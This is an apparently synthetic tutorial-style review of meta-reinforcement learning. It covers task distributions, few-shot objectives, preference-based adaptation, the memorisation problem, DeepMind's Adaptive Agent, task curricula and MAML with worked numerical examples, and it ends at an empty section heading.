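# Meta-reinforcement learning for few-shot adaptation, and adapting agents to human feedback

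## Tasks, policies and learning to adapt

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number measuring how well it did, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned a higher reward. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the program on many related problems so that it learns each new one faster. This training is extensive, but the designer does it once, in a simulator or a laboratory. The program can then adapt quickly, for example when a robot starts work in an unfamiliar kitchen or a software agent gets a new user. Adapting to a user is harder because only the user knows what the agent should do, and people do not give numerical rewards at every step.

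The phrase "learning to learn" comes from psychology. Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, trace it to Harlow, who let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After six rounds he swapped in a new pair, and he repeated this with many pairs. Eventually the monkeys needed only one round with a new pair to know which object to take. Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1980s; Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, cite work by Schmidhuber from 1987 and by Bengio and colleagues from 1990. The deep-learning versions date from 2016, when two groups, led by Duan and by Wang, trained recurrent networks (networks that keep information from one step to the next) on series of related tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement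 Learning*, trace the development from there to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large transformer-based system.

### A single task

A task is one problem the agent may face. Formally it is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T \rangle.$$

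Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the agent can be in and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions it can take. The dynamics $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the probability of each next state, $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward. An episode, one attempt at the task, lasts $T$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

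In a standard meta-RL test, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach a goal at an unknown point on the edge. Versions of this test have been used for years, usually with the goals on only one half of the circle. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) uses a circle of radius 1, actions that move the agent by up to 0.1 along each axis, and episodes of 60 steps. The reward is 1 on every step where the agent is within 0.2 of the goal, and 0 otherwise. The state contains only the agent's position. The goal's location is part of $R$ and hidden from the agent.

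A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed, and a trajectory $\tau$ is the record of what happens when the agent follows it. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. On the half circle, with no discounting, an agent that knew the goal and moved straight towards it at 0.1 per step would enter the rewarded zone at step 8. It would collect a reward of 1 on every step from 8 through 60, for a return of 53.

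An ordinary algorithm has to find such a policy by trial and error. It runs some episodes, makes the actions that preceded high returns more probable, and repeats. An untrained policy moves roughly at random, and sixty random moves typically leave the agent about 0.63 from its starting point, in any direction, while the rewarded zone begins 0.8 away in one direction. Most episodes therefore earn no reward, and a batch of zero returns provides no basis for making one action more probable than another. Beck and colleagues say that a standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn one goal of this kind from scratch. At 60 steps per episode, 300,000 interactions would take 5,000 episodes.

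Botvinick and colleagues give two reasons for this slowness. A neural network has to change its weights in small steps, because large steps overwrite what it learned earlier. A generic network also starts with almost no assumptions about the problem, so it can learn nearly anything but needs a lot of data to rule out the alternatives.

Far larger systems run into the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter language model being trained to fix real bugs in software repositories. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward fell from 0.196 early in the run to 0.181 at the end. When all the attempts in a group score zero, the update to the weights is zero. Even a success gives little guidance, since one reward at the end cannot show which of ten or so commands mattered. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme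 Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), reinforcement learning gives a frontier model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than next-word prediction does.

### Many tasks, and two loops

Learning from scratch also discards what the goals have in common. They all lie on the same arc, at distance 1, and the agent's actions move it in the same way whichever goal is the real one. Meta-RL exploits this by training on a task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$, the range of tasks together with their probabilities. On the half circle, the distribution places a goal uniformly at random along the arc. A distribution could contain any tasks, but Beck and colleagues note that the tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in rewards, dynamics or starting states. For personalisation, a task is one user's preferences and the distribution covers the range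 of users.

Training then has two levels. The inner loop adapts the agent to a single task. It is a function $f_\theta$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ gathered so far on the task and returns the parameters of a policy, $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. It may take a few gradient steps on the policy's weights, carry past observations in a memory, or infer which task the agent is facing. The slower outer loop improves $\theta$. During meta-training it repeatedly draws a task, runs the inner loop on it for a few episodes, measures the return, and adjusts $\theta$ so that the next adaptation goes better. At meta-test $\theta$ stays fixed, and the agent adapts to new tasks, normally ones held out of training.

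The outer loop thus supplies the assumptions that a generic network lacks. After training on enough goals along the arc, the agent no longer has to consider the rest of the plane. Botvinick and colleagues note that a narrow set of hypotheses speeds learning only if it includes the right one. An agent that has learned to search an arc of radius 1 may never find a goal at radius 2.

The few-shot objective makes "the next adaptation goes better" precise. Suppose the agent gets $H$ episodes on each task. In the formulation of Beck and colleagues, with the episodes numbered from 1, the outer loop maximises

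$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\, \sum_{h=K+1}^{H} G(\tau_h) \;\middle|\; f_\theta, \mathcal{M} \right]\right].$$

The outer expectation averages over tasks, and the inner one averages over what happens on a task. The return from the first $K$ episodes does not count, so the agent can explore in them without being penalised for low reward. With $K = 0$, every episode counts from the first step. Both conventions are common. Hoppmann and Scholz measure meta-test performance on separate episodes, after $K$ episodes of adaptation and with no further learning, whereas the recurrent methods of 2016 maximise reward over the whole sequence.

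The choice of $K$ changes what the agent learns to do. Leaving the first episodes out of the return encourages the agent to take risks in them, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so in somebody's kitchen. When a user has to put up with the early mistakes, $K = 0$ is the better measure because it counts them.

### Three ways to face an unknown goal

The half circle is simple enough that we can calculate how much reward different policies can get. The figures below are for steps of length 0.1 with no discounting.

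| Policy | Return, episode 1 | Return, episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, learning from scratch | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| One policy trained on all goals, seeing only its position | at most about 7 | at most about 7 |
| Policy trained to find the goal out | about 37 on average | 53 |
| Policy told the goal | 53 | 53 |

The policy in the second row sees only its own position, so it behaves the same way whatever the goal is. At most about 13% of the possible goals lie within 0.2 of any point, so the best it can do is walk to a point on the arc and stay there, which succeeds about one time in eight. More training does not help, because the policy's input contains no information about the goal.

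A policy that remembers its rewards can do far better. The agent walks to one end of the arc and sweeps along it until it receives its first reward, then stops. A full sweep takes about 40 steps, so it fits inside one episode. The return in that episode falls from 53 when the goal is at the near end to about 21 when it is at the far end. In the second episode the agent goes straight to the goal. With $H = 2$ this policy scores 90 under $K = 0$ and 53 under $K = 1$. Under $K = 1$, stopping at the goal in the first episode doesn't improve the score, because rewards from that episode don't count.

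*MAMBA* (2024) describes the best possible behaviour on its version of the task in the same way, as searching the semicircle in the first episode and going straight to the goal in the second. Trained agents often fall short of this. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows an agent trained with an earlier method, VariBAD, taking several attempts to find the goal and then returning to it by a roundabout path. An agent trained with the paper's own method, HyperX, searched the semicircle more systematically.

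Rare rewards also make meta-training difficult, because the outer loop learns by reinforcement too and at first receives mostly zeros. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) calls meta-training with such rewards extremely difficult, because it amounts to solving many of these tasks from scratch. It therefore assumes a dense reward during meta-training, which gives guidance everywhere and not only near the goal. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) varied the distance to the goal and found that meta-training on the sparse reward alone worked only when the agent could reach the goal by moving randomly. At greater distances, meta-training needed either a dense reward or the paper's own technique, which reuses experience from one task as though it had come from another. Providing a dense reward requires a designer who knows where the training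 goals are, which is easy when they lie on a circle, but when the tasks are people, somebody has to know what each training user wanted.

### Fine-tuning and multi-task training

Few-shot adaptation in meta-RL differs from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model trains on one task or a large pool of data, then trains further on the task of interest. Beck and colleagues use the example of a robot chef. One could train it in a single kitchen and fine-tune it in the customer's, but nothing in the first stage prepares it for the second. Meta-RL trains the robot across many kitchens and scores it on how well it does after adapting, so it learns how to adapt to a new kitchen, including which cupboards to open first.

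Finn and colleagues tested the difference on a navigation problem similar to the circle problem, with goals scattered over a unit square. They compared their meta-trained policy with one pretrained on all the goals and then fine-tuned, one starting from random weights, and an oracle given the goal's position. The meta-trained policy adapted much faster after a single update. On simulated running robots, pretraining was in some cases worse than starting from random weights. A likely reason is that the training tasks conflict, so a robot rewarded for running forwards on one task and backwards on the next learns a compromise that it then has to unlearn.

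Multi-task training (the bottom row of the table) also uses many tasks, but the agent is told which one it is on. It might receive the coordinates of the goal, or a label such as "task 7". Hoppmann and Scholz point out that success is measured on the same fixed set of tasks, with no test on unseen ones. Multi-task training is the easier and better option when someone can supply an informative description of the task. Meta-RL is for cases where the agent has to infer that description itself. It needs more training data and tends to generalise less well beyond the task distribution, so it is mainly worthwhile when the agent has to adapt often.

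Hoppmann and Scholz observe that a large pretrained model can adapt to a new task from a little data, in a process very like a meta-test, although its training did not follow the meta-training scheme.

### When the reward is in somebody's head

So far the agent has at least received a reward when it reached the goal, but if the goal is to satisfy a person's wish, there may be no such signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write either as a function of a robot's sensors, and a rough attempt tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the function but not the person. Asking the person to score every step is also impractical, because the algorithms need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The lack of rewards is a problem for meta-RL because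 most of its methods adapt by using the new task's rewards. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem, noting that a robot built to serve non-expert users cannot rely on receiving per-step rewards through its user interface.

People can fairly easily compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and say which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more readily than consistent scores, and their contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds.

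To learn from such answers the agent needs a model of how they arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

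For a clip of behaviour, the score $r$ is the sum of the rewards along the clip. Suppose a user has a goal on the circle in mind, and the agent shows one clip that spends three steps in the rewarded zone and another that spends one. The scores differ by 2, so the user prefers the first clip with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. This probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. Multiplying both scores by a number greater than 1 makes the user more likely to prefer the higher-scoring clip.

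The formula underestimates human error when the returns are far apart. If a perfect episode has a return of 53 and another has a return of 0, the formula gives a wrong answer a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and no one is that reliable. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random on 10% of queries. This lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps the chance of a wrong answer at 5% or higher.

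Their experiments also give an early comparison of human and simulated answers. On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Answers from a simulated user who always picked the clip with the higher true reward were typically slightly more useful than human answers, which ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. On one task the human answers worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. On Atari games, human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

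Those figures are encouraging, but the contractors were conveying someone else's goal, given to them in a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the researchers could check the result against a known reward. When users have wishes of their own, there is no known reward to check against.

Seven hundred questions is also far too many to ask one user about one task, but knowing the task distribution should reduce the number needed. The half circle is about eight times as long as the rewarded zone is wide, so an agent that already knows the goal is on the arc could in principle locate it with three well-chosen comparisons, if the user always preferred the clip that ended nearer the goal. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) uses this idea by pretraining a reward function on earlier tasks so that a handful of comparisons can adapt it to a new one. Ren and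 colleagues measure how much feedback a method needs by the number of queries, and they require the method to tolerate wrong answers. In their formulation, the comparisons for meta-training come from the training tasks' reward functions, which the designer already has. At meta-test, an oracle replaces the person and answers according to the task's specification, sometimes wrongly.

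## Choosing the training tasks

A small change in the training tasks can determine whether training works. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) trained a point agent to reach goals on a plane. They used MAML, the method of Finn and colleagues that adapts by a few gradient steps, and changed only the size of the square containing the training goals. All five training runs converged when the goal coordinates were between −0.5 and 0.5, the usual range. Three runs converged with a smaller square (±0.3), and with larger squares two converged at ±1 and one at ±2. They kept the settings of the original experiments, so retuning might have made some of the failed runs converge.

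### What differs from task to task

Only the rewards differ between tasks on the half circle, or when a simulated cheetah has to run at different speeds. What the agent has learned about moving stays valid, and it can identify the task only from the rewards. If the dynamics differ instead, for example because the robot's mass changes, the agent can detect this from how its body responds, before it earns any reward. In personalisation, where each user is a task, it is mostly the rewards that differ. The software works the same way for everybody, so the agent can learn little from the software's responses about what a particular user wants. *RL$^3$* (2023) uses a family of tasks in which both rewards and dynamics differ. Each task has 10 states and 5 actions, with randomly drawn average rewards and transition probabilities.

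Task families also differ in breadth. In Dark Room, a test used in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), the agent looks for an unmarked square in a 10 × 10 grid. There are only 100 possible tasks, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and one search pattern solves them all. A family of target speeds is just as narrow, because a single number describes each task. In a varied family, such as the different kinds of robot-arm manipulation in the Meta-World benchmark, the agent has to work out both the kind of task and the target's location.

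### Why the task must be unclear at the start

Varied training tasks are not enough to make an agent learn to adapt. Suppose the floor of the half circle had a different colour for each training goal. The agent could learn which colour goes with which goal, walk straight there and score a perfect 53 without searching. On a floor of a new colour, it would not know where the goal was or how to search for it.

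Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorisation problem. In their formal definition, a model has memorised completely when

$$I(\hat{y};\, \mathcal{D} \mid x, \theta) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $x$ is the current input, $\theta$ the trained weights, $\mathcal{D}$ the data from the new task and $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction. The equation means that, given the input and the weights, the prediction does not depend on the task's data. A designer can prevent this by making the tasks mutually exclusive, so that no single function solves them all. On the half circle, leaving the goal out of the state makes the tasks mutually exclusive.

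Yin and colleagues tested the problem on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In each task, the model sees one labelled example of each of 20 characters and then labels new drawings of them. Designers normally shuffle the labels, so a character can be number 3 in one task and number 17 in the next. When the researchers gave every character a permanent label instead, MAML learned the training characters' labels and ignored the examples, and its accuracy on unseen characters was 7.8%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing.

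Their remedy, meta-regularisation, makes it costly to store facts about the training tasks in the weights. It adds random noise to the weights and trains on

$$\text{prediction loss} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $q(\theta)$ is the distribution of the noisy weights and the second term measures how far it departs from a standard normal distribution. The penalty covers only weights that take no part in adaptation, so using the new task's data carries no penalty. If $\beta$ is too small the model still memorises, and if it is too large the model cannot hold what it needs. With this penalty, accuracy on Omniglot rose from 7.8% to 83.3%.

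Ordinary regularisation does not have this effect. A second problem was to judge how far an object in a picture had turned from its standard position. On unseen objects, a method that summarises the examples in a vector had an error of 8.48. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced this to 6.86, and meta-regularisation reduced it to 2.89. The runs that memorised also had lower training error than the runs that adapted, so choosing between them by training error would have selected a run that memorised.

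These experiments are in supervised learning, but one of the paper's examples resembles the problem of adapting to users. A system recommends medicines, each patient is a task, and the patient's history shows how they responded to earlier prescriptions. The model can memorise the training patients and ignore the histories. Shuffling doesn't help, because nobody can assign medicines to symptoms at random. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) argues more generally that designing exclusive tasks takes a lot of work, has to be redone for each problem, and is not always possible. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (2024) describes a less obvious case, in which each task occupies its own range of inputs. A single continuous function can then fit every task and behave arbitrarily in the gaps between the ranges.

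### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023) is the best-known agent trained on a very broad distribution of tasks. It acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids, which it sees through a first-person camera. It receives a description of its goal, such as holding a black cube, and earns reward on every frame in which the goal is met.

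The tasks are ambiguous because of their production rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. To build a task, the generator picks a random goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules that can make the task unsolvable, and hides a random part of the rules from the agent. In one test task, the black cube does not exist at first. One hidden rule creates it and another destroys the objects needed to make it, so the agent has to find out which rule does which.

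The system allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The training pool contained 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. In training, AdA had one to six episodes on each task, and each episode lasted 10 to 40 seconds. It kept its memory from one episode to the next and lost it when the task changed. At meta-test, its weights stayed fixed, so any improvement came from memory.

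Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the researchers tried two automatic curricula:

- *No-op filtering* runs the agent ten times on a proposed task, alongside a policy that does nothing. It accepts the task only if the agent's scores vary, are not already too high, and differ enough from those of the idle policy.
- *Prioritised level replay* keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the most apparent room for improvement. It estimates this from the error in the agent's own predictions of future reward, $|r_t + \gamma \hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t|$, where $\hat{v}_t$ is the return the agent expects from step $t$ on. Only the last episode counts, because large errors in earlier episodes may just mean that the agent is exploring.

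The main single-player agent used prioritised replay and a transformer memory covering 1,800 time steps. It had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. For the first 4 billion, it also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller agent trained earlier.

Extra episodes improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 others. Both AdA and the people improved with more episodes, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast. The speed of improvement is a better guide than the scores, because the people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Only the people solved a task that required pushing two objects together using a third, a situation that almost never occurs in XLand, and only AdA solved a delicate assembly task.

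The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time.

| Part | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recurrent network, the same with attention (direct access to stored past steps), transformer | The plain recurrent network did not adapt; attention recovered most of the gap to the transformer |
| Curriculum | Random tasks, no-op filtering, prioritised replay | Both curricula beat random tasks by a wide margin; replay did best, especially with many episodes |
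| Number of tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, with a bigger gain for the larger model |
| Complexity | One empty room or many landscapes, with similar numbers of tasks | In the empty room, performance fell once the transformer exceeded 42 million parameters; with many landscapes it was still rising at 75 million |
| Teacher | Largest model with or without a smaller agent to imitate | Without a teacher it did worse than a model a tenth of its size; with one it did better |

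Each comparison used one training run per version, and the settings differed between comparisons, so the gains cannot be added up. The evidence on complexity is the weakest because the two groups had different teachers and different tests.

AdA could also see how many episodes it had left, but its score in the first episode was the same whether it had one episode or eight. It evidently did not take more risks early on when it had later episodes in which to recover. Bauer and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged such risks because rewards counted in every episode (the $K = 0$ convention).

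### What followed

*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) brings the same kind of rules to simple grid worlds that run much faster. OmniRL takes random generation further. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), it trains a transformer on a vast set of artificial MDPs with random transitions and rewards, but works only with discrete states and actions. *ICR-RL* proposes a rival method that skips this training and reuses a general-purpose regression model.

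AdA stopped changing its weights once training ended. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep learning. In their grid world, Banyan, the agent must combine objects in the right order to make a target object. They trained agents on ten task distributions in turn and varied the number of maps and recipes in each.

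With 16 maps and 16 recipes, success at the end of training on each distribution rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, agents started each new distribution at about the level they had reached on the previous one, but then improved little, from 0.79 on the third to 0.81 on the tenth. Their success on the *first* distribution rose from 0.77 to 0.93, although they had stopped training on it. Seth and colleagues conclude that the updates were improving how agents handled what all the tasks had in common, at the expense of learning what was new. Neither a transformer memory nor three continual-learning methods helped, and the same pattern appeared in a physics-based environment. The main experiments used only three runs per setting, but they give a reason not to assume that the broadest training is best for an agent whose weights will keep changing after deployment.

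### Curricula and generated tasks

The evidence for curricula is weaker on small task families. Mehta and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish an agent's behaviour before adaptation from its behaviour after, and favoured tasks on which the classifier could recognise the adapted behaviour. On the plane, this made MAML more stable and improved its results inside and outside the training square. The curriculum made almost no difference when a four-legged "ant" replaced the point, and it did little for an ant learning to run at different speeds. Curricula may help most when a large share of the tasks would otherwise be useless, as in XLand.

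Testing each candidate task also takes computing time. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes a newer approach that uses past evaluations to predict which tasks to train on next. Its experiments include few-shot meta-RL and training language models on problems with checkable answers.

A curriculum needs tasks to choose from, and *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) generates them without a human designer, for cases where the dynamics stay fixed and only the rewards differ. Its theory starts with an agent that visits one randomly chosen goal per episode until it finds the right one. If the agent visits goal $g$ with probability $\rho(g)$, it takes $1/\rho(g)$ episodes on average to find $g$. When the probability $p(g)$ that each goal is the right one is known, the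 best search visits goals in proportion to $\sqrt{p(g)}$.

If two goals have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the square-root rule visits them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the search takes $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.8$ episodes on average. Visiting both equally often takes 2 episodes. But if the designer swaps the probabilities by mistake, the square-root search takes 2.7 episodes, while the even search still takes 2. An even spread therefore has the best worst case when the designer knows nothing about the goals. If the goals were users' preferences, the square-root rule would have the agent try rare preferences more often than they occur.

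To get an even spread in practice, Gupta and colleagues use DIAYN, which trains a policy to behave differently for each value of a label $z$ and a classifier $D$ to predict the label from the states the policy visits. Each label then becomes a task with reward $r_z(s) = \log D(z \mid s)$. A state that the classifier assigns to $z$ with probability 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.1, and one with probability 0.1 gets about −2.3, so the agent has to find the region that belongs to $z$.

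MAML trained on these tasks learned new ones faster than an agent starting from scratch in all three environments tested. It eventually matched MAML trained on hand-made tasks for the moving point and the cheetah, but not for the ant. Hand-made tasks that did not match the test tasks often gave worse results than the generated ones. Even a classifier with random weights produced useful tasks for the point and the ant, which suggests that much of the benefit came from practice with the environment's dynamics. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019) generates tasks while meta-training on them, so the tasks change as the agent improves.

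### Outside the training range, and the cost of breadth

Performance outside the training range depends on how hard the task is as well as how far it is from the range. Mehta and colleagues trained an ant to run at target speeds between 0 and 3. It did better at some speeds just outside the range, near zero, than at the faster speeds it had trained on, because standing still is easy. An average over speeds would hide this. With a simulated humanoid that had to run in different directions, adaptation often reduced performance on tasks where the policy was already weak, and the curriculum did not prevent this.

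A broader task distribution extends these limits but does not remove them. AdA failed with the pushing tool because of a gap in its 25 billion tasks, and in early tests human demonstrations could not make up for such gaps. AdA also stopped improving after a certain number of episodes. When trained with up to six, it kept improving for up to 13. Training with up to 24 episodes and a longer memory let it keep improving for more than half an hour.

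*XLand-MiniGrid* states that faster adaptation requires far more training beforehand, because the agent needs thousands of different tasks. Training AdA took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, with one week for the teacher and four for the agent itself, which was still improving when training stopped. Based on the published compute per step, training the main agent took roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, not counting the teacher or the curriculum's test runs. Once trained, the agent can complete 13 episodes on a new task in less than nine minutes.

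The largest model is not always the best choice for a given amount of computation. When Bauer and colleagues gave every model the same $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, one with 141 million parameters did best, and larger models completed too few training steps to catch up. Much of the larger models' computation went into running them to collect experience, possibly because the code did this inefficiently. Larger models still did better when only the computation for updating the weights was counted.

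## Adapting by a few gradient steps

Finn and colleagues introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017. Unlike AdA, which keeps its weights fixed on a new task, MAML updates them with the same kind of gradient step as ordinary reinforcement learning. Meta-training chooses only the starting weights. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works with any model that learns by gradient descent.

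### The two updates

Each round of meta-training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks, and run the policy with the current starting weights $\theta$ for a few episodes on each.
2. On each task $i$, use those episodes to take a gradient step, which gives adapted weights $\phi_i$.
3. Run the adapted policy for some new episodes on the same task.
4. Change $\theta$ in the direction that would have raised the returns in step 3.

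Write $J_i(\theta)$ for the expected return on task $i$ of a policy with weights $\theta$, which the algorithm estimates from the episodes. The inner update (step 2) and the outer update (step 4) are then

$$\phi_i = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta), \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \sum_i \nabla_\theta J_i(\phi_i),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The returns from step 1 do not count towards the outer objective, so they correspond to the $K$ free episodes of the few-shot objective. At meta-test the agent carries out only steps 1 and 2, and it can repeat them with fresh episodes.

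The outer update differentiates with respect to $\theta$, although the return depends on $\phi_i$. Since $\phi_i$ was itself computed from a gradient at $\theta$, the chain rule brings in second derivatives:

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\phi_i) = \big(I + \alpha \nabla^2_\theta J_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla_{\phi} J_i(\phi_i).$$

The right-hand factor is the direction that would improve the adapted weights. The left-hand factor converts that direction into a change in the starting weights. It contains the matrix $\nabla^2 J_i$, which measures how the inner gradient changes as the starting weights change. For a network with a million weights, this matrix would have a trillion entries. The full matrix never has to be computed, because the update needs only its product with one vector, which takes an extra backward pass through the network.

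### An example with two losses

Suppose there are two tasks and a single weight $\theta$. The first task has loss $\theta^2$ and the second has loss $4(\theta-1)^2$, so their best weights are 0 and 1. Joint training minimises the sum of the losses as they stand. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2\theta + 8(\theta - 1) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = 0.8.$$

The second task is steeper, and it pulls the compromise towards its own optimum.

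MAML minimises the losses after one step. With a step size of 0.1, the first task moves the weight from $\theta$ to $\theta - 0.1 \times 2\theta = 0.8\theta$, which leaves a loss of $0.64\theta^2$. On the second task the gradient is $8(\theta-1)$, so one step removes 80% of the distance to the optimum and leaves a loss of $4 \times 0.2^2(\theta-1)^2 = 0.16(\theta-1)^2$. The best start now satisfies

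$$1.28\,\theta + 0.32(\theta - 1) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = 0.2.$$

Starting from 0.8, the two losses sum to 0.80 before the step and 0.416 after it, while starting from 0.2, they sum to 2.60 before and only 0.128 after. One step sharply reduces the steep task's loss from almost any start, so a good start lies close to the optimum of the task that learns slowly. With a step size of 0.125, the second task would reach its optimum in one step from any start, so the best start would be 0, the first task's optimum.

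A good starting point for adaptation can therefore perform badly before it adapts. In this example, it is initially more than three times worse than the joint compromise, which matters when performance in the early episodes counts.

Averaging the weights of networks trained on individual tasks gives a worse starting point than MAML. Finn and colleagues trained 500 networks, each to reproduce a different sine wave, then averaged their weights and fine-tuned the result on five points from a new wave. After one gradient step, the best version of this method had an error of 2.91, compared with 0.67 for MAML.

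### What first-order versions leave out

First-order MAML drops the second derivatives by replacing the left-hand factor with the identity. In the two-loss example, the gradients at the adapted weights are $1.6\theta$ and $1.6(\theta-1)$, which cancel at $\theta = 0.5$. The total loss after one step is then 0.20. First-order MAML achieves three quarters of MAML's improvement over joint training, but it misses the best starting point because it ignores how much more a gradient step reduces the error on the second task.

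The loss is often smaller on real networks. Finn and colleagues tested both versions on MiniImagenet, where a model has to recognise five new kinds of object from one labelled picture of each. Accuracy was 48.1% with the first-order version and 48.7% with the full one, a difference well within the margin of error. The first-order version also cut the network's computing time by roughly a third. They suggest that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero.

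Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, added a simpler variant called Reptile. It draws a task, trains on it for several steps, and moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained ones. With a single inner step, Reptile is identical to joint training and would settle at 0.8 in the example. With many steps it approaches 0.5, midway between the two optima. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that both shortcuts avoid the heavy memory use of differentiating through a long inner loop. However, both give biased gradients. The bias is irreducible for first-order MAML, and its size is unclear in general for Reptile.

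### The locomotion results of 2017

MAML's best-known reinforcement learning results come from simulated running robots. In one test, a two-legged "cheetah" earned reward for its speed either forwards or backwards, and had to learn which. Each gradient step used 20 episodes of 200 time steps. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with a version that adjusted only a context vector, a few extra numbers fed into the network, and not the policy's weights.

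| Average return | Before adapting | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |
| Context vector only | −40.49 | −44.08 | −38.27 | −42.50 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first step, which is what meta-training had optimised. Adapting only the context vector had worked about as well as MAML for moving a point to a goal on a plane, but it achieved nothing on the cheetah. Beck and colleagues describe a later method, CAVIA, that also adapts only a context vector and may overfit less when tasks need little adaptation.

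The striking cheetah result came from a test that was easy in two ways. There were only two tasks, running forwards and backwards, so the agent had met both in training. The reward also reveals the correct direction as soon as the robot moves, so the agent doesn't need to search for it. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out that a linear policy can solve the half-cheetah, and that an untrained one can learn it in a few gradient steps. They advise researchers to "stop using half-cheetah."

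Finn and colleagues also set harder tests, in which the cheetah or a four-legged ant had to match a target speed drawn from a continuous range. MAML performed well on these after two or three gradient steps. Finn and colleagues evaluated the best policy from up to 500 rounds of training, whereas Mehta and colleagues, whose results were much less stable, evaluated the final policy.

### Giving credit for informative episodes

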